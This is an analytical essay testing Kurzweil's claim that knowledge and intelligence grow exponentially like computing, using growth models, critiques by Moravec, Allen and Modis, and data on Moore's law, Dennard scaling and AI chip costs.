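# Do intelligence, knowledge and communication grow the way computing hardware does?

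## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Accelerating change is the idea that technology, and the knowledge behind it, improves by more in each period than in the one before. The usual example is computing hardware. For decades, the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys has roughly doubled every year or two. A bolder thesis is that communication, knowledge and intelligence rise on the same family of exponential curves as computing, and will go on rising. Its best-known advocate, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, bases it on a "law of accelerating returns", according to which the products of any evolutionary process, including technology, improve exponentially.

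Kurzweil's claim widened as he restated it. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) wrote mostly about computing, but also about communications technology, whose growth he called "even more explosive than in computation". In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) added the amount of human knowledge and the size of the economy, and forecast that by 2100 the nonbiological part of human intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. In the latest version, *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) expects computing to keep getting cheaper after transistors reach their physical limits. He puts the "Singularity", a merger of human and machine intelligence too radical for people today to comprehend, at around 2045.

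The historian Henry Adams proposed a law of this kind a century earlier. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, he measured progress by the world's coal output and estimated that the usable power from it had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. A traveller in 1905 could hire 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean, and halving that every ten years back to 1835 gave 234 horsepower, which he thought accurate enough. He admitted that he could find no basis for a ratio for the intensity of heat, as opposed to its volume, but used the ten-year figure for convenience. He then extended the law to earlier centuries and to human thought. The same step, from a quantity with good figures to one with hardly any, recurs throughout the later history of the idea.

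Others soon made similar claims more loosely. The architect Daniel Burnham told a town-planning conference in London in 1910 that knowledge was growing geometrically, an older word for exponentially. The designer Buckminster Fuller coined "ephemeralization" for the trend of doing more with less in his 1938 book *Nine Chains to the Moon*. Time's review mentioned the book's chronology of scientific events since 3400 B.C. and Fuller's belief that all basic industries in the United States would be socialized within a decade. By the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann was talking of an approaching "singularity" in human history, a term Kurzweil later adopted.

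### Shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, so that a quantity starting at x₀ and growing by a fraction r each year stands at x₀(1 + r)ᵗ after t years. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, this makes a straight line. To find the doubling time, set (1 + r)ᵗ equal to 2 and take logarithms:

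doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

A quantity growing at 7% a year doubles in about 10 years, as in Adams's coal example. At 41% a year it doubles in about 2 years, the pace of Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 24 months. Both are exponential, but over forty years the slower rate produces a 15-fold increase and the faster one an increase of about 930,000-fold. Showing that knowledge grows exponentially would therefore not show that it grows the way computing hardware does, because the rate of growth matters at least as much as the shape of the curve.

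Kurzweil uses a lake on which lily pads double every few days to explain why exponential growth surprises people. The owner sees the pads cover less than 1% of the water, goes on holiday, and returns a few weeks later to find the whole lake covered, because seven doublings multiply the covered area by 128. Kurzweil calls the point at which such a trend becomes noticeable the "knee of the curve". The term is a little misleading, because an exponential grows at the same proportional rate everywhere, and rescaling the vertical axis moves the apparent knee. The parable also ends when the lake is full, which is when the pads run out of room to grow.

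Double exponential growth is faster still, because the percentage rate itself grows exponentially, so the curve bends upward even on a logarithmic axis. Kurzweil claimed this shape for computing in 2001. By his figures, speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote, so annual growth rose from 26% to 41% to 100%. His later figures do not clearly continue this pattern. In 2024 he reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. If the comparison ends in 2023, the last year on his graph, computing per dollar doubled about every sixteen months. Doubling every year would have produced a factor of about 262,000. The comparison is rough, because he may have built the two series somewhat differently, but he describes the newer graph as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic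 scale, which means ordinary exponential growth.

A logistic curve, or S-curve, starts out like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling K. Its formula is

x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1)e⁻ᵍᵗ)

where g is the initial growth rate in continuous terms (ln 2 for something that doubles each period). The table starts three quantities at 1 and gives the logistic a ceiling of 1,000.

| Periods | Linear (adds 1) | Exponential (doubles) | Logistic (ceiling 1,000) | Logistic falls short of exponential by |
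|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 15.8 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 60.2 | 6% |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 204 | 20% |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 12 | 13 | 4,096 | 804 | 80% |

The exponential and logistic curves are nearly the same for the first six doublings. The logistic falls below the exponential by a percentage almost exactly equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached, so an observer with measurements accurate to about 10% could hardly tell the curves apart until the process was a tenth of the way to its limit. Early data also don't show where the limit is, because raising the ceiling from a thousand to a million would only delay the divergence by ten doubling periods.

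Slowing growth shows up in the percentage growth rate, or equivalently in a lengthening doubling time, before it shows up in yearly gains. A logistic curve makes its largest yearly gains around its inflection point, at half the ceiling, when its percentage growth rate has already fallen to half its original value.

Kurzweil had already called Moore's law an S-curve in 2001. He argued that a new technology takes over as each old one flattens, so that successive logistic curves add up to a continuing exponential. What a flattening record would prove therefore depends on whether it covers one technology or a succession of them.

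### What the numbers count

"Twice as much" is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, which statisticians call a ratio scale. Hours, dollars and bits per second are all measured on ratio scales. Celsius is an interval scale, on which you can compare differences but not ratios. Its zero marks the freezing point of water, so a day at 20° is not twice as warm as a day at 10°. IQ is at best an interval scale, since test-makers set the average at 100 by convention.

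Percentage growth depends on where a scale puts its zero. If the average score on a test rises from 100 to 110 to 121, it grows by 10% each time. But if the zero is arbitrary, we can subtract 90 from every score, and the averages become 10, 20 and 31, which is growth of 100% followed by 55%. Moving the zero doesn't change the size of one gain relative to another (11 points against 10), so we can still ask whether progress on such a scale is speeding up, but not how long it takes to double. Some scales, such as decibels, are logarithmic by construction. On these scales, a straight line in points corresponds to exponential growth in the underlying quantity, so a forecaster who reports only the points will make the growth look slower than it is.

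Kurzweil's most quoted figure has this problem. He predicted that the twenty-first century would see about twenty thousand years of progress "at today's rate", which assumes that progress comes in units that can be added. His evidence is the shrinking interval between major innovations. Those intervals can be measured in years, which form a ratio scale, but that doesn't establish whether the wheel and the World Wide Web count as steps of equal size.

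People easily mistake inputs for outputs. For example, Adams noted that engines in 1900 got three to four times more power from each ton of coal than engines had sixty years earlier. If power doubled every decade, as his wording suggests, then tonnage doubled only about every fourteen years, and better engines supplied the rest of the growth. The gap between input and output is wider for intelligence. Its inputs are researchers, money and arithmetic operations, and we have to measure whether the results grow in proportion. Kurzweil accepts this when he calls hardware of human capacity necessary but not sufficient for human-level ability.

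Kurzweil's mathematical model of computing has separate variables for computing power per unit of cost, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and spending on computation. It assumes that power is proportional to knowledge. Nobody measures the knowledge, which grows exponentially in the model because computing power does. Kurzweil calls the assumption conservative because independent innovations multiply each other's effect. But that multiplication also means that speed can grow exponentially while knowledge grows only linearly. If each innovation doubles speed, engineers who add one innovation every year achieve a 1,024-fold gain in ten years.

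Similarly, counts of volume may not measure content. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price plotted the growth of scientific publication by counting journals and papers, which may repeat one another or turn out to be wrong. A network that carries twice as many bits may be carrying the same film to twice as many people. Kurzweil notes that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997%, but this doesn't measure how much biologists have learned from the sequences, and it is not clear what unit would.

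### What "inevitable" might mean

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil's law as an attempt to prove the Singularity "not just likely but inevitable". People use "Singularity" for claims of very different strength, and they often cite evidence for the weakest as if it supported the strongest.

Sometimes the claim means only that the past record fits a smooth curve. Writing in 2001, Kurzweil finds it strange that a chaotic history of invention and competition yields such regular trends. He holds that anyone who had plotted the number of Internet hosts on a logarithmic axis in the 1980s could have foreseen the boom of the 1990s. Data can settle whether a record fits such a curve, but a forecaster can easily pass over the technologies that stalled.

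A forecast adds the claim that the curve will continue. Kurzweil makes this claim about computing when he writes that "we can confidently predict its continuation". The first rows of the table show that a good fit alone cannot establish this. The forecaster also needs to explain what drives the growth and how far off the ceiling is.

The strongest claim is that growth would continue whatever people chose to fund or stop. Adams comes close to it when he writes that his law "cannot be supposed to relax its energy to suit the convenience of man", though the same chapter allows that the mind, if it behaves like a vegetable, must reach its limits of growth. Kurzweil expects the coming decades to dispel the "illusion" that people have their hand "on the plug". That passage is about a future of near-vertical growth, so it shouldn't be read as a claim about the research budgets of 2001.

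He reports a rival view of those years from Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who took Moore's law to be "a set of industry expectations and goals". If Isaac was right, the curve could be smooth, and predictable as long as the industry kept to its plans, without being inevitable in this last sense, because companies can give up a goal.

Kurzweil's own equations also make growth depend on spending. In his model, constant spending reduces the double exponential to a simple one, and with no spending, knowledge and computing power stop growing. He would presumably answer that spending is part of the process, because success attracts money. That seems a fair explanation of why people have kept paying, but it does not show that they could not have stopped.

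Several questions therefore apply to any curve offered as evidence for the general thesis. What is the unit, and does it have a true zero? Over how many doublings does the record follow an exponential, and would a logistic curve fit it equally well? Who or what drives the growth, and does it depend on an input, such as money or researchers, that is also growing exponentially and cannot do so forever? Has the percentage growth rate begun to fall, even if each year's absolute gain is still larger than the last?

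## Kurzweil's argument that one law covers them all

Kurzweil offers a mechanism as well as graphs. His 2001 essay treats the improvement of computers as one case of evolution and attributes the growth to a feedback he finds in every evolutionary process. If that feedback works the same way everywhere, the good figures for computing can stand in for the ones nobody has for knowledge or intelligence.

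### From evolution to computing

The first premise is that an evolutionary process uses the products of one stage to make the next. Kurzweil's biological examples are DNA, which recorded what earlier evolution had achieved, and the animal body plans of the Cambrian explosion, after which organs such as the brain could develop quickly. Engineers similarly use existing computers to design new ones. He infers that the rate of progress rises exponentially, and so do the "returns" of the process, meaning its speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power. In a second feedback, people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself increases.

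Kurzweil cites the shrinking intervals between major shifts as evidence, starting with the origin of life. The first forms of life took billions of years to develop, the major shifts of the Cambrian tens of millions, and Homo sapiens hundreds of thousands. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, and by 1000 A.D. a major shift took only a century or two. He estimates that the rate of such shifts now doubles every decade. At that pace, a century would produce 10/ln 2 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years of progress at the starting rate. His figure of twenty thousand years is higher, which would be consistent with the doubling time also shortening.

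The claim that new S-curves keep the exponential going rests on the history of computing. Kurzweil uses "paradigm" to mean a method of solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, and he counts five in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. This history contains four replacements in about a century, all in a field already known to have kept improving. That is a small sample from which to conclude that a new paradigm will always arrive in time to keep the growth exponential.

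Critics of such extrapolations point to rabbits in Australia, which multiplied exponentially until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil answers that an evolutionary process draws on two "relatively unbounded" resources, its own growing order and the chaos of its surroundings. In technology, the chaos consists of human ingenuity and changing markets. He makes the same point in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), where he says that an evolutionary process is not a closed system. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit but does not expect anyone to come near it this century.

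### How intelligence enters

To include intelligence in his argument, Kurzweil measures it in the same unit as computing, calculations per second. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ for one brain. The total for the human race, counted as ten billion brains, is 2 × 10²⁶. Because brains and computers are now on the same axis, he can estimate the year when a thousand dollars will buy the capacity of a brain.

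On a logarithmic axis, an error in estimating how much computation the brain requires matters little. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimates that simulating what the brain's regions do requires 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that simulating the details of every neuron requires about 10¹⁹. That thousandfold difference is only about ten doublings. The choice of calculations per second as the unit matters more. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, objects in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that faster thinking is not necessarily better thinking.

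Kurzweil calls hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for a human-level machine, which also needs the software of intelligence. He favours getting this software by copying the brain, eventually with scanning robots the size of blood cells that travel through its capillaries. He expects scanners to follow the law too, with better resolution in each generation. But the software will follow the same curve as the hardware only if our understanding of the brain keeps pace with the scanners' resolution. Kurzweil asserts in the 2005 appendix that it does. He writes there that the formulas for computing are "similar for other aspects of evolution", among which he includes our knowledge of human intelligence, but he fits only data for computing.

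### The model of computing and knowledge

In Kurzweil's model, V stands for computing power per unit of cost and W for knowledge of how to build computers. Besides taking power to be proportional to knowledge, he assumes that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power:

V = C₁W

dW/dt = C₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W. A quantity whose increase is proportional to its size grows exponentially:

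W = W₀e^(C₁C₂t)

Here W₀ is the starting stock of knowledge. The 2001 version has no such stock, so taken literally it describes a world that begins with no knowledge and never acquires any. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* corrects this.

Kurzweil then adds spending on computation, N, which he takes to grow exponentially, so that N = N₀eⁿᵗ. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to spending times power:

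dW/dt = C₂NV = C₁C₂N₀eⁿᵗW

Dividing both sides by W shows that the percentage growth rate of knowledge is C₁C₂N₀eⁿᵗ, which itself grows exponentially. Integrating gives

W = W₀ exp[(C₁C₂N₀/n)(eⁿᵗ − 1)]

This is a true double exponential. The solution that Kurzweil printed in 2001 is a different formula:

V = Ca(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t)

Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this reduces to Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²). The growth rate is then proportional to t, so it rises by the same number of percentage points every year. If the rate went from 20% to 40% in fifty years, then after another fifty it would reach 60% under the printed formula but 80% under a double exponential. The slip affects only the 2001 derivation, since the 2005 appendix has the right form and the curve Kurzweil fitted to the computing data was always a double exponential.

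### The exponent that decides the shape

Correcting the algebra leaves the larger difficulty, which is the assumption of proportionality. A more general equation gives knowledge an exponent:

dW/dt = kW^φ

The returns parameter φ measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds or slows the making of new knowledge, and k stands for a constant research effort. Kurzweil's model without spending is the case φ = 1. For any other value the solution is

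W = [W₀^(1−φ) + (1−φ)kt]^(1/(1−φ))

If φ is below 1, knowledge grows as a power of time, and its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Growth is a straight line at φ = 0 and roughly follows the square of time at φ = 0.5. If φ is above 1, the bracketed term reaches zero at a finite time, t = W₀^(1−φ)/((φ−1)k), and W becomes infinite. Every curve in the table starts at 1 and initially grows by 7% a year.

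| Years | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 11 |
| 28 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 7.1 | 2,500 |
| 40 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 16 | infinite since year 28.6 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 20 | 1,097 | – |

With constant effort, then, growth is exponential only if φ is exactly 1. The fact that each stage helps to build the next shows at most that φ is greater than zero.

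The roboticist Hans Moravec had already found that such models are sensitive to their assumptions. His *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) first assumed that each addition to knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, so that V = exp(W). If people then add knowledge at a steady pace, like the engineers with their one innovation a year, the result is an ordinary Moore's law with no feedback. Smooth growth in computing therefore does not by itself show that a feedback exists. If computers do the research instead, the same link between V and W makes speed infinite at a finite date. Moravec thought the link "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and he tried weaker ones. V = W gave exponential growth, but V = W² was enough to make speed infinite at a finite date again.

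Kurzweil calls his assumption that V is proportional to W conservative. He acknowledges in the 2005 appendix that if V were instead proportional to W raised to any power above 1, his equations would produce an infinity in finite time. He rejects such exponents because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because "the trends to date match a double exponential process".

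He then derives the double exponential a second way, without assuming that spending rises. He adds a term W ln W to the growth rate of knowledge, by analogy with a network of n users, whose value he puts at n log n. Starting from W = 1, this gives W = exp(eᵗ − 1). Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had valued networks at n² instead, and a W² term would make knowledge infinite in finite time. Kurzweil has a fair reason for preferring n log n for networks, since a network of twice the size is not worth twice as much to each user, but he has no measurement of how knowledge helps to produce knowledge. He chose the term to match computing's past growth, so the model is not independent evidence that this growth must continue or that other kinds of knowledge grow the same way.

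Growing effort changes the picture again. Let N now stand for research effort, growing at rate n, and let λ measure how much extra effort adds. At λ = 1, twice the researchers make twice the discoveries, and λ is lower if they duplicate each other's work. Then

dW/dt = kN^λW^φ

Dividing by W gives a growth rate of g = kN^λW^(φ−1). With φ below 1, rising effort pushes g up and rising knowledge pulls it down. The two balance when λn = (1−φ)g, so in the long run

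g = λn/(1−φ)

If φ is 0.5, λ is 1 and the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, knowledge grows by 8% a year and doubles about every nine years. This growth is exponential, but its rate depends on how fast the workforce grows. If the workforce stops growing, knowledge grows only as a power of time. Better tools that raise k increase the amount of knowledge but don't change its long-run growth rate. So if research effort was also growing exponentially, exponential growth in knowledge is not evidence that φ = 1.

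### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued against inferring progress in intelligence from progress in hardware in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in October 2011. AI Impacts, in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, lists three ways they thought the missing software could arrive: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way of duplicating brains, or an equivalent built from scratch. They doubted that the first could come by 2045 without a massive acceleration of neuroscience, and they thought a "complexity brake" was slowing the field instead. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they argue that the brain's structure gets harder to understand as researchers learn more, because closer study keeps revealing more variation. They also argue that a full wiring diagram would not be enough,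 just as a bird's complete anatomy would not be enough for an engineer to simulate its flight.

In the model, the objection that discovery gets "harder as we learn more" is a claim about φ. Taken literally, it means that a constant number of researchers discovers less each year, so φ is negative. But any φ below 1 is enough to stop knowledge from sustaining exponential growth by itself. Knowledge would still grow exponentially if effort kept growing. With φ = −1, λ = 1 and a workforce growing by 4% a year, for example, knowledge would grow by 2% a year.

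Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments of the 2005 book. He argued that the brain repeats the same structures an enormous number of times, and that the genome is far too small to specify every circuit separately, so researchers would need to understand the repeated pattern rather than each instance of it. This seems a good reply to the claim that the task is endless, because it makes the task smaller. But it does not show that each discovery makes the next one easier, which the law requires.

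This dispute has become less relevant. Kurzweil now cites large language models such as GPT-4 as encouraging steps towards general intelligence, and credits recent progress in AI to better algorithms and large amounts of data. This approach is closer to building intelligence from scratch than to deriving it from a finished science of the brain. So Allen and Greaves may have been right about neuroscience without identifying what limits machines.

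### Modis and the S-curve

*There Will Be No Singularity* (Modis, 2011) criticizes the curves themselves. Its simplest argument is that every exponential in a real growth process is part of some logistic curve. Modis found that an exponential fits cumulative American oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic does, but that the two separate after that. Yet American oil also illustrates Kurzweil's reply that a new method takes over when an old one is exhausted. Since Modis wrote, shale drilling has lifted annual output above its 1970 peak.

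Modis also argues that a chain of S-curves adds up to a larger S-curve, which has its own ceiling, with slow periods between the steps. He cites Italy's railways, which spread in three waves, and the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four phases over three centuries. In his scheme, the steps become shorter as the larger curve approaches saturation. If a manufacturer's products change three times as often as they once did, he estimates that the underlying technology is about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil instead takes shrinking intervals as a sign of acceleration. Deciding between these interpretations requires knowing whether the steps are also getting smaller, but there is no agreed unit for the size of an innovation.

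Modis and Kurzweil have also drawn opposite conclusions from the same list of milestones. Modis compiled the dates of 28 turning points, from the Big Bang to the Internet, and Kurzweil used them to illustrate acceleration. Modis assumes all milestones are equally important and defines the change each one brings as its importance divided by the time until the next. An exponential fit to these values put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018 and 2020, with infinite change before the end of 2023. A logistic fit put the next milestone in 2033.

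The predicted infinity did not arrive. The prediction followed from the method, because intervals that shrink by a constant factor at each step add up to a finite time. This is growth with φ above 1, whereas Kurzweil's model has φ = 1. I would not count the failed prediction as a success for the logistic fit, however, since someone could reasonably add large language models to the list a decade before 2033. Modis himself says milestones may crowd together near the present only because people remember recent events better.

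Modis's statistical criticism is stronger. Kurzweil judged his exponential fit to American GDP by its correlation with the data, but correlation is close to 1 for almost any pair of steadily rising curves. Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic, and found that the logistic cut the chi-squared statistic, a measure of misfit, from 3,250 to 1,112. Some improvement was likely, because the logistic has an extra adjustable number, the ceiling, and includes the exponential as a limiting case. But the comparison does show that a high correlation was not enough to establish that the growth was exponential.

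Modis is less convincing about where the ceilings are. He expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off for some years at 33% of the population. That is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's remark in 2024 that social media and smartphones connect a majority of humanity. Modis's two fits to world population differ even more. Data for the twentieth century give a ceiling on the order of ten billion people, while data for the past two thousand years give 1.75 trillion, with an uncertainty of up to 75%.

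### The 2024 version

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps both the law and his date of 2045 for the singularity. He also still expects a machine to pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, conversing by text indistinguishably from a person. He repeats that exponential growth does not imply infinite rates of change. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he had explained that he meant "singularity" as a metaphor drawn from a black hole's event horizon, past which it is hard to see.

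In 2001 Kurzweil applied the law to any evolutionary process. In 2024 he states it more narrowly, saying that information technologies such as computing get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. This is closer to what his data cover, although he still credits the law with driving improvements across a wide range of measures of human well-being.

The straight line in his new graph of computing power per dollar shows a steady growth rate, which is also hard to reconcile with his old model. In 2005 he assumed that spending on computation was growing exponentially, and if that continued, his equation required the growth rate to keep rising. A steady rate alongside rising spending fits φ below 1 better than φ = 1, at least if computing power is still proportional to knowledge.

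Kurzweil's argument about intelligence depends on a change of units. He writes that evolution added roughly one cubic inch of brain matter every 100,000 years, whereas the price-performance of computing now doubles about every sixteen months. Brain volume here grows by a constant amount, while price-performance, the ratio of speed to cost, grows by a constant percentage. He does not explain how to convert either into intelligence.

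## Computing hardware

Moore's law began as a claim about cost. In 1965 Gordon Moore ran the research laboratories of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until defects spoil so many of the larger chips that the cost per component rises again. That cost was then lowest at about 50 components per chip. The number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the cost of making a component to fall to a tenth within five years.

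Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke down the 65,000-fold rise in complexity that annual doubling since 1959 had produced. He attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips, about 32 to finer lines, and the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called "cleverness", such as wasting less of the surface on wiring and on the gaps that isolate components. He thought cleverness could yield at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines alone would have doubled complexity every 1.7 years, and he forecast a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. The popular doubling time of 18 months appears in neither paper.

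The smooth curve was therefore the product of several separate improvements, and one of them could run out while the others continued. This happened again thirty years later, when improvements in transistor speed ran out.

### Clock speed and energy

Clock speed is the number of steps a processor takes per second. Kurzweil assumed in 2001 that it would rise together with the number of transistors. Every 24 months, a chip would have twice as many transistors, and each would run twice as fast because electrons had less distance to travel. Computing power would therefore quadruple in that time, or double every year.

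Clock speeds rose quickly for a time. According to the economist William Nordhaus, the median computer ran at 8 million cycles per second in the 1980s and at 1.8 billion in 2000–2006. That is a doubling about every two and a half years.

Engineers call the rule that made this possible Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly

P = CV²f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the frequency of switching. If engineers shrink every dimension and the voltage by a factor s, then C falls by s and V² by s², while f can rise by s. Power per transistor falls by s², and so does the area it occupies. The chip can then hold s² times as many transistors, each running s times as fast, without getting any hotter. Moore had noted in 1965 that smaller structures could run faster for the same power per unit area.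 But doubling the density means s = 1.41, so this rule alone makes each transistor 41% faster, less than the doubling Kurzweil assumed.

Dennard scaling ended around 2004. Voltages could not keep falling, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when off. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) describes how limits on power and heat then stalled clock speeds. Chip makers instead put several processors, or cores, on each chip, which helps only with work that can be split up. Coyle and Hampton traced the effect in the SPEC benchmarks, an industry-standard set of test programs. Processors' speed on a single task grew more slowly after about 2005, while the number of tasks they finished per hour kept growing at nearly the old rate until about 2015.

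The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has continued to improve, doubling every two years according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Epoch AI's topic page *AI energy use*, with entries from 2026, still gives roughly 40% a year. Nvidia's H100, the chip that dominated AI spending in 2023 and 2024, performs up to 1.4 trillion operations a second per watt on 16-bit numbers, or about 0.7 trillionths of a joule per operation. Under Dennard scaling, the energy of one switching event, CV², falls by a factor of s³. With density doubling every two years, efficiency would improve by 68% a year, so 40% is a clear slowdown if the two measures are comparable.

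### What a dollar buys

Kurzweil preferred to measure speed per dollar because it captures every kind of improvement, including those unrelated to transistors. He plotted the instructions per second that $1,000 in constant dollars bought on 49 "famous" calculators and computers, starting with the machines used in the 1890 US census. He based his claim of double exponential growth on this plot.

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 devices with calculation by hand. On his scale, a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds has a computing power of 1. Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a unit of computing power fell by a factor of about seven trillion.

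The two series differ for the early twentieth century. Kurzweil finds that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, while Nordhaus finds hardly any improvement until a sharp break around 1944. Nordhaus recounts a 1946 contest in Tokyo in which a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four events out of five. But he considered the prices and speeds of only 12 pre-1940 devices reasonably reliable, and estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three.

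The record since 1945 is much better. The table converts the logarithmic rates reported by Nordhaus and by Coyle and Hampton to ordinary percentages. CPUs are the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. GPUs are video graphics chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. Since about 2010, programmers have increasingly used them for machine learning. The last row comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and hardware.

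| Period | Hardware | Growth in computing per dollar, per year | Doubling time in years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | Computers | 57% | 1.5 | Nordhaus |
| 1955–65 | Computers | 53% | 1.6 | Nordhaus |
| 1965–75 | Computers | 44% | 1.9 | Nordhaus |
| 1975–85 | Computers | 24% | 3.2 | Nordhaus |
| 1985–95 | Computers | 110% | 0.9 | Nordhaus |
| 1995–2006 | Computers | 84% | 1.1 | Nordhaus |
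| 2000–05 | CPUs | 57% | 1.5 | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2005–15 | CPUs | 23% | 3.4 | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–22 | CPUs | 3% | 21 | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2006–15 | GPUs | 39% | 2.1 | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–22 | GPUs | 21% | 3.7 | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2023–25 | AI chips | 49% | 1.7 | Epoch AI |

Between 1945 and 2006, computing per dollar doubled about 41 times, or once every year and a half on average. Probably few other quantities have grown so fast for so long. A double exponential requires the growth rate to climb steadily, but it fell for three decades, then jumped in the late 1980s. Nordhaus could not explain the slow years. Kurzweil published his formula in 2001, after the slowest decade since the war had been followed by the fastest, so an upward-bending curve was bound to look like a good fit.

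The slowdown in CPUs after 2015 is probably less severe than it looks in the table. The 3% is an average over four benchmarks, and on one of them (speed on a single task with fractional numbers) computing got more expensive. Without that benchmark, the average is about 9% a year, still far below the old pace. GPUs improved faster than CPUs, though they slowed too, so the overall rate depends on which chips people buy. Coyle and Hampton combined the two under three assumptions about the share of GPUs and got 4%, 15% and 21% a year for 2015–2022.

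Epoch's figure weights each AI chip by what buyers spent on it. The series covers only twelve quarters, during which performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, and the 90% confidence interval for annual growth is 36% to 66%. Growth was 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. But a longer comparison gives the same overall rate. Nvidia's GB300, on sale from 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its 2016 P100, which is growth of 49% a year over nine years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives this rate too, and reports that the computing used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year, mostly because companies use more chips for longer.

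These rates depend on how one counts an operation. A chip can do more operations per second if it stores each number with fewer bits, but the numbers are then less precise. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only operations on 32-bit numbers so that chips can be compared. Epoch multiplies operations by their width in bits, so twice as many operations on numbers half as wide give the same total.

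AI developers benefit from narrower numbers because their models still work at low precision. The P100's narrowest fast format was 16 bits, and the GB300's is 4. Counting raw operations, the gain between the two chips is about 150-fold (about 74% a year) rather than 37-fold. But this part of the improvement follows an S-curve with a known ceiling, because a number needs at least one bit and engineers can halve the width only twice more.

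### Denser transistors, but hardly cheaper ones

Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports an analysis by Milind Shah of Google, who found that the cost of 100 million transistors has stayed flat or risen since 2012, when the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production of its "28-nanometre" generation. (Such names once referred to a real dimension on the chip, but in recent generations they are only labels.) If Shah is right, the part of Moore's 1965 claim about cost stopped holding more than a decade ago, while the number of transistors on a chip kept rising.

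Transistor density is still rising, but more slowly. Live in the Future, a little-known technology site, puts it at about 292 million transistors per square millimetre for the 3-nanometre generation of 2022 and 358 million for the 2-nanometre generation of 2025. Density therefore rose 23% in three years, and at that pace it would take about ten years to double. This is only one step, however, and the step before it brought a 70% gain.

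Estimates of cost per transistor conflict. A wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips, cost under $5,000 ten years ago and about $30,000 in the 2-nanometre generation, according to HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive*. Live in the Future assumes $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer and concludes that the move to 2 nanometres made each transistor 22% more expensive. But PhoneArena cites a report that 3-nanometre wafers already cost $25,000 to $27,000. At those prices, and with the same densities, the move made each transistor 2% to 10% cheaper. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* estimates that the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI chip will rise from about $5.40 in TSMC's 5-nanometre generation to about $11 in its 1.6-nanometre one.

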